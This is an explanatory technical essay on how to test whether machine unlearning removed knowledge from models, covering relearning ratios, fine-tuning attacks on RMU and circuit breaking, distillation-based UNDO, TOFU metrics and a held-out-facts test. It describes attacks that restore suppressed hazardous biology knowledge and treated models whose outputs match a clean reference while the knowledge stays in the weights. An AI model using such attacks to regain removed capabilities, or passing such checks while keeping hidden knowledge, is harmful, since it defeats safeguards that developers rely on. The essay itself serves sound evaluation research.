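The choice between a weak and a strict filter barely changed the ratio for Wikipedia biology, but in Rathi and Radford's experiment with medical knowledge, the choice of reference model changed it by a factor of almost nine.

They fine-tuned their models on papers from PubMed, an index of medical research, until the loss on medical text matched the unfiltered model's. They tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and kept the one that reached the target in the fewest steps. They list only one chosen rate for each model size, so the RMU model and the filtered models may have shared it. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

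| Reference | Relearning ratio of the RMU model |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.67 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 0.33 |
| Token filtering by removal | 0.08 |

The defended model is the same in every row, but a tester who compared it only with the document-filtered model would find that RMU left a modest head start, perhaps small enough to attribute to chance or a poor learning rate. With only the token-removal model for comparison, the same tester would conclude that RMU had removed almost nothing.

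Neither tester has quite the right reference. The document-filtered model had trained on medical passages scattered through other documents, so it already knew some medicine and learned the rest quickly. That makes RMU look better than it is. The token-removal model had trained on text interrupted by placeholders, so some of its slowness may come from this odd training and not just from ignorance of medicine. That would make RMU look worse than it is. The right value probably lies between 0.08 and 0.67. The RMU model had a head start over all three references, though the size of the head start varied. A relearning ratio therefore means little unless the tester also reports how the filter worked.

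The gap between RMU and filtering also grew with model size. Rathi and Radford measured the compute needed for relearning as a share of pretraining compute. That share was smaller for larger models of every kind, but it fell faster for RMU than for any of the filters. A test on a small model may therefore make a treatment look more thorough than it would on a large one.

The smaller models in the Wikipedia experiment unexpectedly gave the lower ratio. Both experiments compared RMU with document filtering, and the ratio was about 0.15 at 254 million weights and 0.67 at 1.8 billion. Wikipedia is tidier than the web, and most of its biology is probably in articles about biology, so a document filter should leave less of it behind. The strength of RMU also differed. Shilov and colleagues applied it for 250 steps, while Rathi and Radford applied it for 1,000, well past the point where the loss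 on medical text began to level off. Applying RMU for longer does more damage, which the model has to repair before it can reach the target. This explanation is a guess, since neither experiment varied the strength of RMU. Still, RMU can be applied at different strengths, so there's no reason to expect the same ratio every time.

### Ten thousand steps against circuit breaking

The models in both experiments were too small for tests of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their 6.9-billion-weight models by training them on the corpus of threat-related papers that accompanies WMDP-Bio. They made two passes through it, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By their count, this was longer than any attack in ten earlier studies on models of at least a billion weights. They attacked each model four times, twice by adjusting all its weights and twice by training a small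 set of added weights (a method called LoRA, which takes less compute), and averaged the results. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

The defended models were the unfiltered model after circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training. Before the fine-tuning attack, circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering did slightly better on the fill-in ones. The filtered models resisted the attack best on both kinds of question, and O'Brien and colleagues put the advantage over circuit breaking at more than an order of magnitude.

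The experiment didn't measure how many tokens each model needed to reach a fixed score, so it doesn't give a relearning ratio directly. If a tenfold advantage means that the circuit-breaking models needed less than a tenth of the tokens to recover, the ratio is below 0.1. The estimate can't be much more precise, because the unfiltered model scores only slightly above chance on the fill-in questions. The target is therefore close to the starting point, and chance variation in the scores can make it unclear when a model reaches it.

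The learning rate is a more serious worry. O'Brien and colleagues used the same rate, 0.00002, for all their models. Rathi and Radford ran a search and chose a rate 25 times higher for their largest model. Larger models generally need lower rates, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a mistake. But a rate that low might be enough to undo a safeguard and still be too low to teach a new subject efficiently, which would exaggerate the advantage of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their attacks as strong as they could, and they acknowledge that different attacks would probably extract more.

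### Why one study's slow is another's fast

A tester divides a model's relearning token count by the reference's because the raw count depends mostly on how much there is to learn. In these experiments, slow relearning took tens or hundreds of millions of tokens, but 0.1 million could be slow for a different forget domain. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget 500 invented facts, each of which takes 40 tokens to state. One pass through all of them is 20,000 tokens. If the reference needs five passes to learn them, it takes 0.1 million tokens, which is less than half of one step in the Wikipedia experiment. A defended model that recovers the facts after one pass has a ratio of 0.2.

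The size of the original training run also matters. The strictly filtered Wikipedia model needed 92 million biology tokens, about 2.5% of its pretraining dataset. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion on which they trained each model. The two groups also counted tokens differently. Shilov and colleagues counted only biology tokens, although half of each batch was other text, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on the same papers twice and counted them both times.

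Dividing by the reference's count doesn't remove the influence of the target score. A simple model makes this clear. Suppose that hidden knowledge gives the defended model a head start worth $H$ tokens, and that repairing the damage from the treatment takes $c$ tokens. After that, the defended model learns exactly as the reference does. For any target beyond the head start,

$$T_D(s)=T_R(s)-H+c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho(s)=1-\frac{H-c}{T_R(s)}.$$

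In the Wikipedia experiment, $H-c$ is 79 million tokens (92 million minus 13 million), and the ratio is 0.14. If the tester had chosen a lower target loss, one that took the strictly filtered model 300 million tokens to reach, the same $H-c$ would give a ratio of 0.74. The defended model would look much closer to ignorant even though it hadn't changed. Real learning curves won't follow this formula exactly, but a very ambitious target will generally push the ratio toward 1, because both models spend most of their time learning things that neither ever knew. That is a good reason to use the unfiltered model's score as the target, because hidden knowledge could take a model that far and any further improvement would be new learning.

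The relearning ratio helps to tell whether a treatment left knowledge in the weights, but an attacker cares only about the total time and money that relearning takes. A defended model with a ratio of 1 is still dangerous if a model never trained on the subject can learn it in an afternoon. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing time. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

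### An image classifier that recovers in five steps

The clearest contrast between a treated model and a retrained one comes from image classification, where reference models take little compute to train. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) used ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as a language model. It sorted small photographs into ten categories, and they made it forget five of them, one at a time. Their method, UnAct, finds the units near the end of the network that contribute most to recognizing the category and weakens them. They compared it with Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks weights that matter much more for the forgotten category than for the training data as a whole. For each forgotten category, they also retrained the classifier without it.

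On ordinary tests, UnAct looked better than SSD. The original classifier recognized 97.9% of pictures in the categories it was meant to forget. This fell to 5.0% after UnAct and 14.2% after SSD, while the retrained classifiers scored 0%. Muizz and colleagues then trained every model for a few steps, using five pictures of the forgotten category and more from the other categories in each step.

| Classifier | Before relearning | After five steps |
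|---|---|---|
| UnAct | 5.0% | 87.3% |
| SSD | 14.2% | 33.6% |
| Retrained without the category | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on 25 or fewer pictures restored most of what UnAct had suppressed, but had no visible effect on the classifiers that had never learned the category. The treatment that scored better before relearning lost its effect faster.

Three details make the contrast less clear than it looks. The retrained classifiers started from a network trained on ImageNet, a huge photograph collection that includes many birds, cats and dogs, so they had already learned what a bird looks like and lacked only the label. A classifier can also improve while still scoring 0%, because a picture counts as correct only when the right category scores higher than all nine others. Finally, SSD badly damaged one of its five classifiers, which recognized less than 10% of pictures in the categories it was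 supposed to keep. Some of SSD's slower recovery may be due to this kind of damage.

Muizz and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, a smaller network that they trained from scratch, so its references had no earlier exposure. After ten steps with five pictures each, the reference for the ten-category task was still at 0%, while the UnAct network had recovered to 36.8% and the SSD network to 68.1%. On the hundred-category task, the reference reached 1.2%, UnAct 83.6% and SSD 40.2%. Both treated networks recovered far more than the reference on both tasks, but SSD recovered more than UnAct on the first task and less on the second.

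In a further variant, each step used only one picture of the forgotten category, and the fine-tuning itself damaged the networks. On the hundred-category task, the reference's accuracy on the categories it was supposed to keep fell to 4.4% after 50 steps, so Muizz and colleagues drew no conclusion from that variant. A tester should monitor performance on the retain domain during relearning, since damage from the attack will make the reference look slow to relearn regardless of what it was trained on.

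### What the whole curve adds

A relearning ratio compares how long two models take to reach the same score and ignores their scores along the way. Those intermediate scores can show whether a model was learning the material anew, regaining access to knowledge it still held, or recovering from damage.

Rathi and Radford's RMU model started with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, compared with about 3.6 for the token-removal model. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary of about 100,000 the same probability would have a loss of 11.5, so the RMU model was predicting medical text little better than random guessing, even though it had trained on a great deal of medicine. The token-removal model did far better because medical papers are still mostly English. Ignorance of medicine therefore can't explain the RMU model's high loss. RMU had disrupted the model's processing of the text. The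 RMU model's loss fell sharply within a couple of steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models improved gradually from the start.

Because of this pattern, the choice of target can reverse the verdict. If a tester set the target at a loss of 3.6, the token-removal model would meet it without any training, while the RMU model would need at least a few steps. The ratio would be infinite, and the RMU model would appear to have less of the knowledge than a model that never learned it. At the unfiltered model's loss, the ratio is 0.08. Similarly, the circuit-breaking models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment started with lower scores than the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions and later overtook them. A tester can guard against such reversals by reporting the ratio at several targets or plotting both curves.

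Relearning curves can also differ when the ratio of relearning times is 1. The gradient-masking model and the strictly filtered model both needed 350 steps to relearn biology, which suggests that masking had removed the subject as completely as strict filtering. But the masked model was also slightly worse at general knowledge, and Shilov and colleagues wondered whether this explained its slow relearning. To check, they fine-tuned earlier checkpoints from the filtered models' pretraining runs that had about the same loss on general knowledge as the masked model. The masked model reached the target at about the same time as the weakly filtered checkpoint, so general weakness wasn't the explanation.

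At first, however, the curves differed. The masked model's biology loss started higher and fell faster than the weakly filtered checkpoint's, and then the two followed the same path to the target. Shilov and colleagues suggest that masking had removed some of the biology only superficially, so it came back quickly, and had removed the rest more deeply. The early drop could also be repair, as it probably was for RMU, because the rest of the network must adjust when some weights are set to zero. We can't tell which it was from loss alone, because loss falls in the same way whether a model is recovering old facts or regaining the ability to use the ones it is being taught.

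## Why matching the never-trained model's answers is not enough

After RMU, a model predicts medical text far worse than a model that never trained on medicine, so its outputs alone show that it doesn't merely lack medical knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to match the outputs of a reference model that had never learned the forget domain. The trained models behaved almost exactly like the reference, but they relearned the domain much faster than the reference learned it.

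### Copying a model that never learned Korean

Lee and colleagues used small models based on the design of Google's Gemma 2. In their language experiment, Korean was the knowledge to remove and English the knowledge to keep. The unfiltered model had 100 million weights and trained on about 2 billion tokens, half of them English and half Korean. The reference model trained on 1 billion tokens of English and no Korean. (They call this model the "oracle" and use "reference model" for the one that has the knowledge.)

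In the arithmetic setting, the models had 300 million weights. The unfiltered model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division from equations and short word problems, mixed with three times as much English text. The reference model trained on more English text in place of the multiplication and division. Both trained for 1,000 steps, or about 100 million tokens.

Korean and multiplication are harmless, but they are more practical forget domains than virology. Korean has its own alphabet, and the researchers generated the arithmetic problems themselves, so they could keep nearly all of the target material out of the reference model's training data.

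They then trained the unfiltered model to copy the reference. Training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. At each position in a text, both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

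where $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $p_S(v)$ is the student's. Suppose the teacher considers two tokens equally likely. If the student gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. If it gives them 52% and 48%, the divergence is 0.0008. This is a much stricter comparison than checking whether both models give the same answer, but it can miss small traces. A student that reserved 1% of its probability for the correct Korean word, where the teacher gave that word almost none, would add only about 0.01 to the divergence.

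The data for this training included both Korean and English for the language model and all four operations for the arithmetic model, so the student had to copy the teacher's mistakes too. The training was also extensive. The language model made a full pass through the mixed data at the same peak learning rate as in pretraining, and the arithmetic model trained for another 1,000 steps. In both settings the divergence fell close to zero.

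Lee and colleagues trained a second student on the same text to copy the same teacher. This student started from random weights, so it had never learned any Korean or multiplication.

### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the teacher on the forget domain for 500 steps. For Korean this took about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in the unfiltered model's pretraining. For arithmetic it took about 2 million tokens, three-quarters of them ordinary English. They tried ten learning rates, tested the models every five steps, and at each test used the learning rate that had led to the most recovery so far.

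| Model | Starting weights | What it trained to predict | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The unfiltered model's | The teacher's outputs | Fast |
| Fresh student | Random | The teacher's outputs | Slow |
| Teacher (the reference) | Random | Text without the forget domain | Slow |

The copy relearned quickly in both settings, and the fresh student relearned at about the same speed as the teacher. This held at every learning rate tested, so a badly chosen rate can't explain it. Lee and colleagues report learning curves rather than the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed score, so their results don't give a relearning ratio.

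The fresh student makes the experiment convincing. It and the copy learned from the same teacher on the same text and ended with almost the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from the weights they started with. The fresh student also rules out the possibility that the copying itself prepared the model to learn Korean. Like the copy, this student was trained on Korean text to match the teacher's uninformed guesses, and it gained no clear advantage over the teacher.

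A likely explanation is that many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, and training tends to settle on one near the starting point. Once the outputs agree, lowering the loss doesn't require removing anything that no longer affects them. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that a classifier can match a retrained model's output on every example and still have different internal activations. That difference alone is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because doubling all the activations in the last hidden layer and halving the weights applied to them would change the activations without hiding anything.

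Their relearning experiment is more informative. They made image classifiers forget one of ten categories, then fine-tuned them on five pictures from it and counted the epochs until they recognized at least 90% of test pictures in that category. Of ten classifiers retrained without the category, seven reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. Classifiers treated with SSD, the weight-shrinking method, took 25 to 35 epochs, although both they and the retrained classifiers had recognized none of the pictures before relearning. But classifiers treated with another method, Amnesiac, never recovered in three attempts, even though their activations were much further from the retrained models' than SSD's were. Activations that differ from a retrained model's are therefore not a reliable sign that knowledge remains.

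### How fair was the comparison?

The language experiment breaks one of the rules for a fair reference, because the teacher trained on half as many tokens as the unfiltered model. Both trained on the same amount of English, but the unfiltered model had an extra billion tokens of general practice at predicting text, which could explain some of the copy's speed. A reference also trained on a billion tokens of a third language would have been a better match.

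Two other results make this explanation unlikely to account for the whole gap. The fresh student also trained on more text than the teacher, because it copied the teacher's outputs on both English and Korean, but it relearned no faster. In the arithmetic setting, the unfiltered model and the reference trained on the same number of tokens, and the copy still relearned much faster than the reference.

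A smaller problem in both settings is that the copy went through two rounds of training, pretraining and then copying, while the fresh student went through only one. A useful control would be a second never-trained model, pretrained separately and then trained to copy the first. If it relearned as slowly as the fresh student, the copy's advantage would have to come from the forget domain rather than the additional training.

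The strength of the attack also affects how to interpret the arithmetic scores. Under the strongest attack, even the never-trained arithmetic model reached about 50% on multiplication and division, compared with 87% for the unfiltered model before any treatment. The multiplication problems used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, so a model could learn many of the 400 possible problems in 500 steps. Without the reference, a tester who saw a treated model rise from zero to 50% might have concluded that half the skill had survived.

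### Scores that only compare outputs

The result undermines a common way of scoring unlearning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around 200 invented authors, scores unlearning this way. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on all the questions and answers, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. They fine-tuned the reference model in the same way, but without the material on those authors.

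For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, they calculate a truth ratio:

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a reworded version of the correct answer, $A$ is a set of five similar but wrong answers, and the exponents adjust for answer length. For example, one invented author writes historical fiction. A model with this knowledge should assign a higher probability to "historical fiction" than to "romance", which makes the ratio low. There is no particular reason for a model never trained on text about the author to assign the right answer a higher probability.

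The benchmark then compares the treated model's ratios with the reference's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The resulting p-value, called forget quality, is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value above 0.05 means the test can't reliably distinguish the two models. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), a paper on unlearning for generative models, still uses this score.

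A copy made by Lee and colleagues' method would assign nearly the same probabilities as the reference to both right and wrong answers. Its truth ratios would therefore be nearly the same, and its forget quality should be high. Lee and colleagues didn't run this test, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of forget quality. The high score would correctly show that the copy's outputs closely match the reference's, but the copy would still contain the knowledge.

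Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, provide more direct evidence. They assembled 30 models that had learned about the forgotten authors and 30 that hadn't, and checked how well twelve metrics separated them. The truth ratio did best, correctly ranking a pair of models, one from each group, about 95% of the time. They then took unlearned models that had passed as clean on a metric, retaught them the forgotten answers, and compared the change in the metric's score with the change for a reference model given the same training. On a scale where 1 means that the unlearned models recovered no faster than the reference, the truth ratio scored 0.43. It is good at detecting whether an ordinary model learned some facts, but much less reliable on the models testers need to assess, whose outputs have been altered by an unlearning treatment.

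More thorough comparisons of outputs don't solve this problem. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, describe a model whose forget quality improved from about $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-5}$ after treatment, although it still recited word for word the answers it was supposed to forget. A p-value of $10^{-5}$ is still a clear failure, so the score would mislead only someone who looked at the improvement. They propose a broader measure, FADE, which generates answers from the treated and never-trained models and adds the KL divergences in the two directions. FADE is better at catching a model that avoids only the benchmark's wording. But Lee and colleagues' copying reduced one of these divergences almost to zero when measured on ordinary text instead of generated answers, so their copy would probably get a good FADE score too.

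Some researchers think unlearning should be judged by a model's outputs. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that a retrained model is not a reliable standard, because a model can misbehave even when its training data contained nothing that needed removing. This is a fair objection to using the reference as a model of good behavior. Controlling outputs may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning. It isn't enough when an attacker can train the model, since the copy in Lee and colleagues' experiment started with almost ideal outputs but stopped producing them within a few hundred training steps.

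### Copying into fresh weights

The results from the fresh student suggested that a developer could leave hidden knowledge behind in the old weights by copying the model's visible behavior into new ones. In practice the developer would have no never-trained model to copy, so Lee and colleagues treated the unfiltered models with one of three unlearning methods and then distilled each treated model into a student with random weights.

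The three methods were RMU, GradDiff and MaxEnt. GradDiff trains a model to have a high loss on forget-domain text and a low loss on retain-domain text. MaxEnt trains it to give every token the same probability on forget-domain text.

All the distilled students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the reference, even though the teachers' outputs were nothing like the reference's. After MaxEnt, the language model's loss on Korean was 12.4, about what it would get by treating the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely. After GradDiff, the loss was 35, far worse than random guessing. So matching the reference's outputs was neither enough to remove the knowledge nor necessary. Some of the students' slowness may come from having to unlearn these strange outputs before they could learn Korean, and the relearning curves don't show how much is due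 to that rather than to missing knowledge.

How well distillation works depends on how well the teacher was unlearned. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 7% on multiplication and division, while MaxEnt left it with 80% and 1%. The RMU model's student was also less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt model's student.

A teacher can also reveal knowledge on text that seems harmless, so distillation into fresh weights removes only knowledge that none of the teacher's outputs reveal. For example, if a teacher has learned that both bats and camels carry a certain virus, it may give "camels" some probability when predicting the animal's name in a sentence that mentions only bats. A student that copies those probabilities can learn that camels carry the virus without training on any text that says so. *Dataset distillation for memorized data*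 (2025) demonstrates an extreme version with simple classifiers. Given the teacher's full outputs on enough examples, a student could recover the teacher's weights, and with them the labels of memorized examples that it had never been shown.

### UNDO: damage the weights, then repair them

Training a student from random weights takes about as many steps as pretraining did. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a partial version called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, damages the weights of the resulting model, and repairs the damaged copy by distilling the undamaged one into it. The damage follows the formula

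$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the weights after unlearning and $N$ for random numbers like those that a new model starts with. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model is lost, and $\beta$ controls the size of the noise. With $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and with both at 1 the result is a new random model. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, which Lee and colleagues used for their main comparisons, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The noise turned out to matter much less than the shrinking.

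To see how close UNDO came to filtering, they attacked the models and calculated

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is a model's performance on the forget domain after relearning. A value of 0 means that UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that the model resisted as well as the never-trained one. Robustness rose with $\alpha$, and so did the number of steps needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the never-trained model with 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining. About half of the robustness took roughly 30% of the compute. Competing methods that aim to make unlearning harder to reverse lost much more of their effect under the longest attacks.

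These savings are probably smaller than they look, because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher. The usual rule of thumb is that running a model on some text takes about a third as much computation as training it on the same text. If the teacher and student were the same size and used equal batches, 60% to 80% would become 80% to 107%. The extra computation matters less to a developer who already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one, since only the unlearning step would be new.

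UNDO also needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while perfect filtering needs a decision about every document. A classifier can make those decisions, though, and the one O'Brien and colleagues built for biology used labeled documents equivalent to only about 0.05% of their pretraining collection. UNDO's more important advantage is that a developer can apply it to an existing model and check the unlearned teacher's behavior before distilling it.

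The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about two billion weights, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They had only enough compute to distill on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion used in the original pretraining. This was too little to repair heavy damage. With $\alpha=0.6$, the model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 25%, which is chance, so they used $\alpha=0.25$ and lost about five points. The treated model relearned more slowly than models treated with RMU or MaxEnt alone, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues expect better results from developers with more compute and the original training data. They also didn't compare the treated model with a version of Gemma never trained on the hazardous knowledge,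 so their experiment can't show how much of that knowledge UNDO removed.

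## Training on some removed facts and testing on others

When pretraining a reference model is impractical, a tester can use Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test, which doesn't need a second model. After a developer tries to remove a set of facts from a model, the tester retrains the model on most of them and asks it about the rest. If no fact in the set helps the model guess another, the retraining can't supply the missing answers, so any that return were still in the weights.

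### How the held-out-facts test works

Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Learning one of these dates doesn't help someone guess the other. The tester splits facts like these at random into T, for training, and V, for validation. The developer's treatment covers both groups. The tester then fine-tunes the treated model on T, which Deeb and Roger call retraining on T, and measures its accuracy on V.

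Answers to V can return for at least two reasons. The treatment may have taught the model to withhold a whole class of facts, in which case retraining it to answer T makes it answer V as well. Or the treatment may have damaged something that both groups depend on. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made a small Llama model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, and the same update weakened its knowledge of Spain's capital 84% as much. Retraining on a few capitals could repair the shared part and bring back the others. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a related effect in models trained on synthetic facts. Fine-tuning on new facts shifted the internal representations of all the old ones together, so the models stopped recalling them. Recall later returned, although the models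 never saw the old facts again.

The test also allows much more training than a relearning test, because longer training on T doesn't teach the model the answers to V if the two groups are independent.

### Four sets of facts and three treatments

Deeb and Roger prepared four datasets, each with five groups of 157 four-option questions. Four groups (628 questions) formed T and the fifth formed V.

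| Dataset | Contents | Why one fact shouldn't reveal another |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | The events are unrelated |
| MMLU | Academic exam questions in ten broad categories | T and V never share a category |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Near-duplicates and skill-based questions are gone |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | The years are random |

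WMDP needed the most cleaning. Some of its questions test the same fact in different words, and others test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. Deeb and Roger deleted the skill questions by keyword and used a language model's measure of similarity to find near-duplicates. They set the threshold so strictly that only 785 of 3,260 questions remained, and they think keeping most of the deleted ones would have done no harm.

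Their main model was Llama 3 8B, which had learned the first three datasets in pretraining and which they fine-tuned on the birthdays. They applied RMU, GradDiff and Random Incorrect Answer, which trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as if it were true. Unlearning used plain sentences written by GPT-4o, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact, not just one phrasing of it.

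Any treatment can lower a score by damaging the model, so for their main results Deeb and Roger chose a strength at which accuracy on the retain domain fell by no more than 5% of its original value. They then retrained each model on T for six passes at six learning rates. They repeated this with a second choice of V and kept the settings that gave the highest accuracy on V.

### The recovery rate

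Their measure of failure is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}.$$

The original model goes through the retraining too, because practice with the question format may raise its score as well.

Here is an example with invented numbers. V has 157 questions with four options each, so random guessing gets about 39 right (25%). The original model, after retraining on T, gets 102 right (65%). The unlearned model gets 47 right (30%) before retraining on T and 91 (58%) after. The recovery rate is 91/102, or 89%.

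That number slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that had lost the knowledge and guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of 39/102, or 38%. Subtracting the 39 correct guesses from both counts gives 52/63, so the attack recovered about 83% of the accuracy above chance.

For the three datasets that Llama had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every treatment. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to Years so heavily that retain accuracy dropped to 25%, retraining on T restored most of the dates. They also tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy. The birthdays were the exception, with recovery rates below 35% for gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer.

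### Would a never-trained model improve too?

All of this assumes that training on T would not raise accuracy on V in a model that had learned neither. If it would, some of the 89% in the example is new learning. A filtered model can check the assumption directly. The tester retrains it on the same T with the same search over settings, and calculates the excess recovery:

$$E=\big(A_D^{\text{after}}-A_D^{\text{before}}\big)-\big(A_R^{\text{after}}-A_R^{\text{before}}\big),$$

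where $A$ is accuracy on V, $D$ is the defended model and $R$ is the reference. Suppose the filtered model rises from 30% to 37%. The defended model rose from 30% to 58%, so the excess recovery is 28 minus 7, or 21 percentage points.

Test-taking tricks are probably the biggest threat to this method. A model trained on hundreds of WMDP-Bio questions with their answers could easily learn to choose the longest option, which O'Brien and colleagues found scores 46% without any knowledge of biology. With an original score of 65%, that would be a recovery rate of 71%. Sondej and Yang saw a hint of this on cybersecurity questions. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy (52%) and in one of the other seven (14%), but these are too few questions to be confident.

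Dates are all the same length, but their order could still help a model guess the right one. If the wrong options are years drawn at random from either side of the right year, the right year is one of the two middle years three times in four. A model that always chose one of the middle years would then score 37.5%.

These tricks can't account for the whole recovery. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 and found that RMU models reached 64.9% on WMDP-Deduped and 68.3% on Years after retraining, higher than any known trick gets. However, the original model scored only 63.2% on Years before any retraining, so retraining evidently adds something besides recovered facts. A reference would show how much retraining can raise the score of a model that lacks the knowledge.

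The facts in T and V may also overlap unintentionally. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) splits the questions about each of TOFU's invented authors evenly between the two groups, but acknowledges that this doesn't make the facts separate. An author's birthplace, for instance, is a clue to the language of their books. Deeb and Roger's first version of Random Birthdays accidentally included a few names twice, with different birth years, and retraining on T seemed to recover the unlearned birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three treatments. They don't explain why so few duplicates had such a large effect.

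Learning the question format is a milder problem. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that a little training on one question format improves a model's recall of facts it never saw in that format. This is a legitimate way to uncover facts that a model still has. A model without the facts can learn only to answer in the expected format, which might raise its score from below chance to chance. The reference model would gain those points too, so they would cancel out of the excess recovery.

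A filtered model's score would also be a better floor than the 25% expected from guessing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled WMDP cybersecurity questions test harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. A model that kept its usual 58% accuracy on those questions and guessed on the rest would score 30%. *SHRED* (2026) found that only 46% of the correct cybersecurity answers shared even one long keyword with the texts the benchmark provides for unlearning, so a model could learn many of the answers elsewhere.

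Deeb and Roger ran the control for one dataset. They retrained the original Llama, which had never been trained on the invented people, on T. Its highest accuracy on V was 31.2%, or 49 of 157 questions, about ten more than expected from guessing. Luck could explain the excess if they kept the best result from several learning rates and passes, as they did elsewhere. In that case, a model with no knowledge would score about 31% under this procedure, and the recovery rates below 35% on the birthdays mean that retraining recovered almost nothing.

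But the random birth years were the facts most clearly independent of one another. Deeb and Roger give no such control for Years, MMLU or WMDP-Deduped, nor do Guo and colleagues or Sondej and Yang report one in their main results. The original Llama can't serve as the control for these datasets because it already knows many of the answers.

For biology, the models that EleutherAI released make the check feasible. A tester could apply RMU to the unfiltered model, then retrain both it and the weakly filtered model on the same T. The main difficulty would be telling excess recovery apart from chance. The excess would probably be no larger than 9 points, which was the unfiltered model's lead over the weakly filtered one on the 868 screened WMDP-Bio questions. If V held a fifth of the questions, chance would typically move each model's score by 3.6 points. Repeating the test five times, so that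 every question is in V once, would reduce this to about 1.6 points. The check is much harder for Years, because a filter would have to find every mention of each event's date on the web.

### What a low score proves

Low accuracy on V may only mean that the attack was too weak. Deeb and Roger give the example of a treatment that hides each fact in a different part of the model. Learning to reveal the facts in T would then not help the model reveal those in V.

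To see how serious this is, they taught Llama the random birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the model. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's dates rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83%. So the test can detect fairly fine-grained hiding, although a treatment applied to an ordinary model might hide facts in ways this one didn't.

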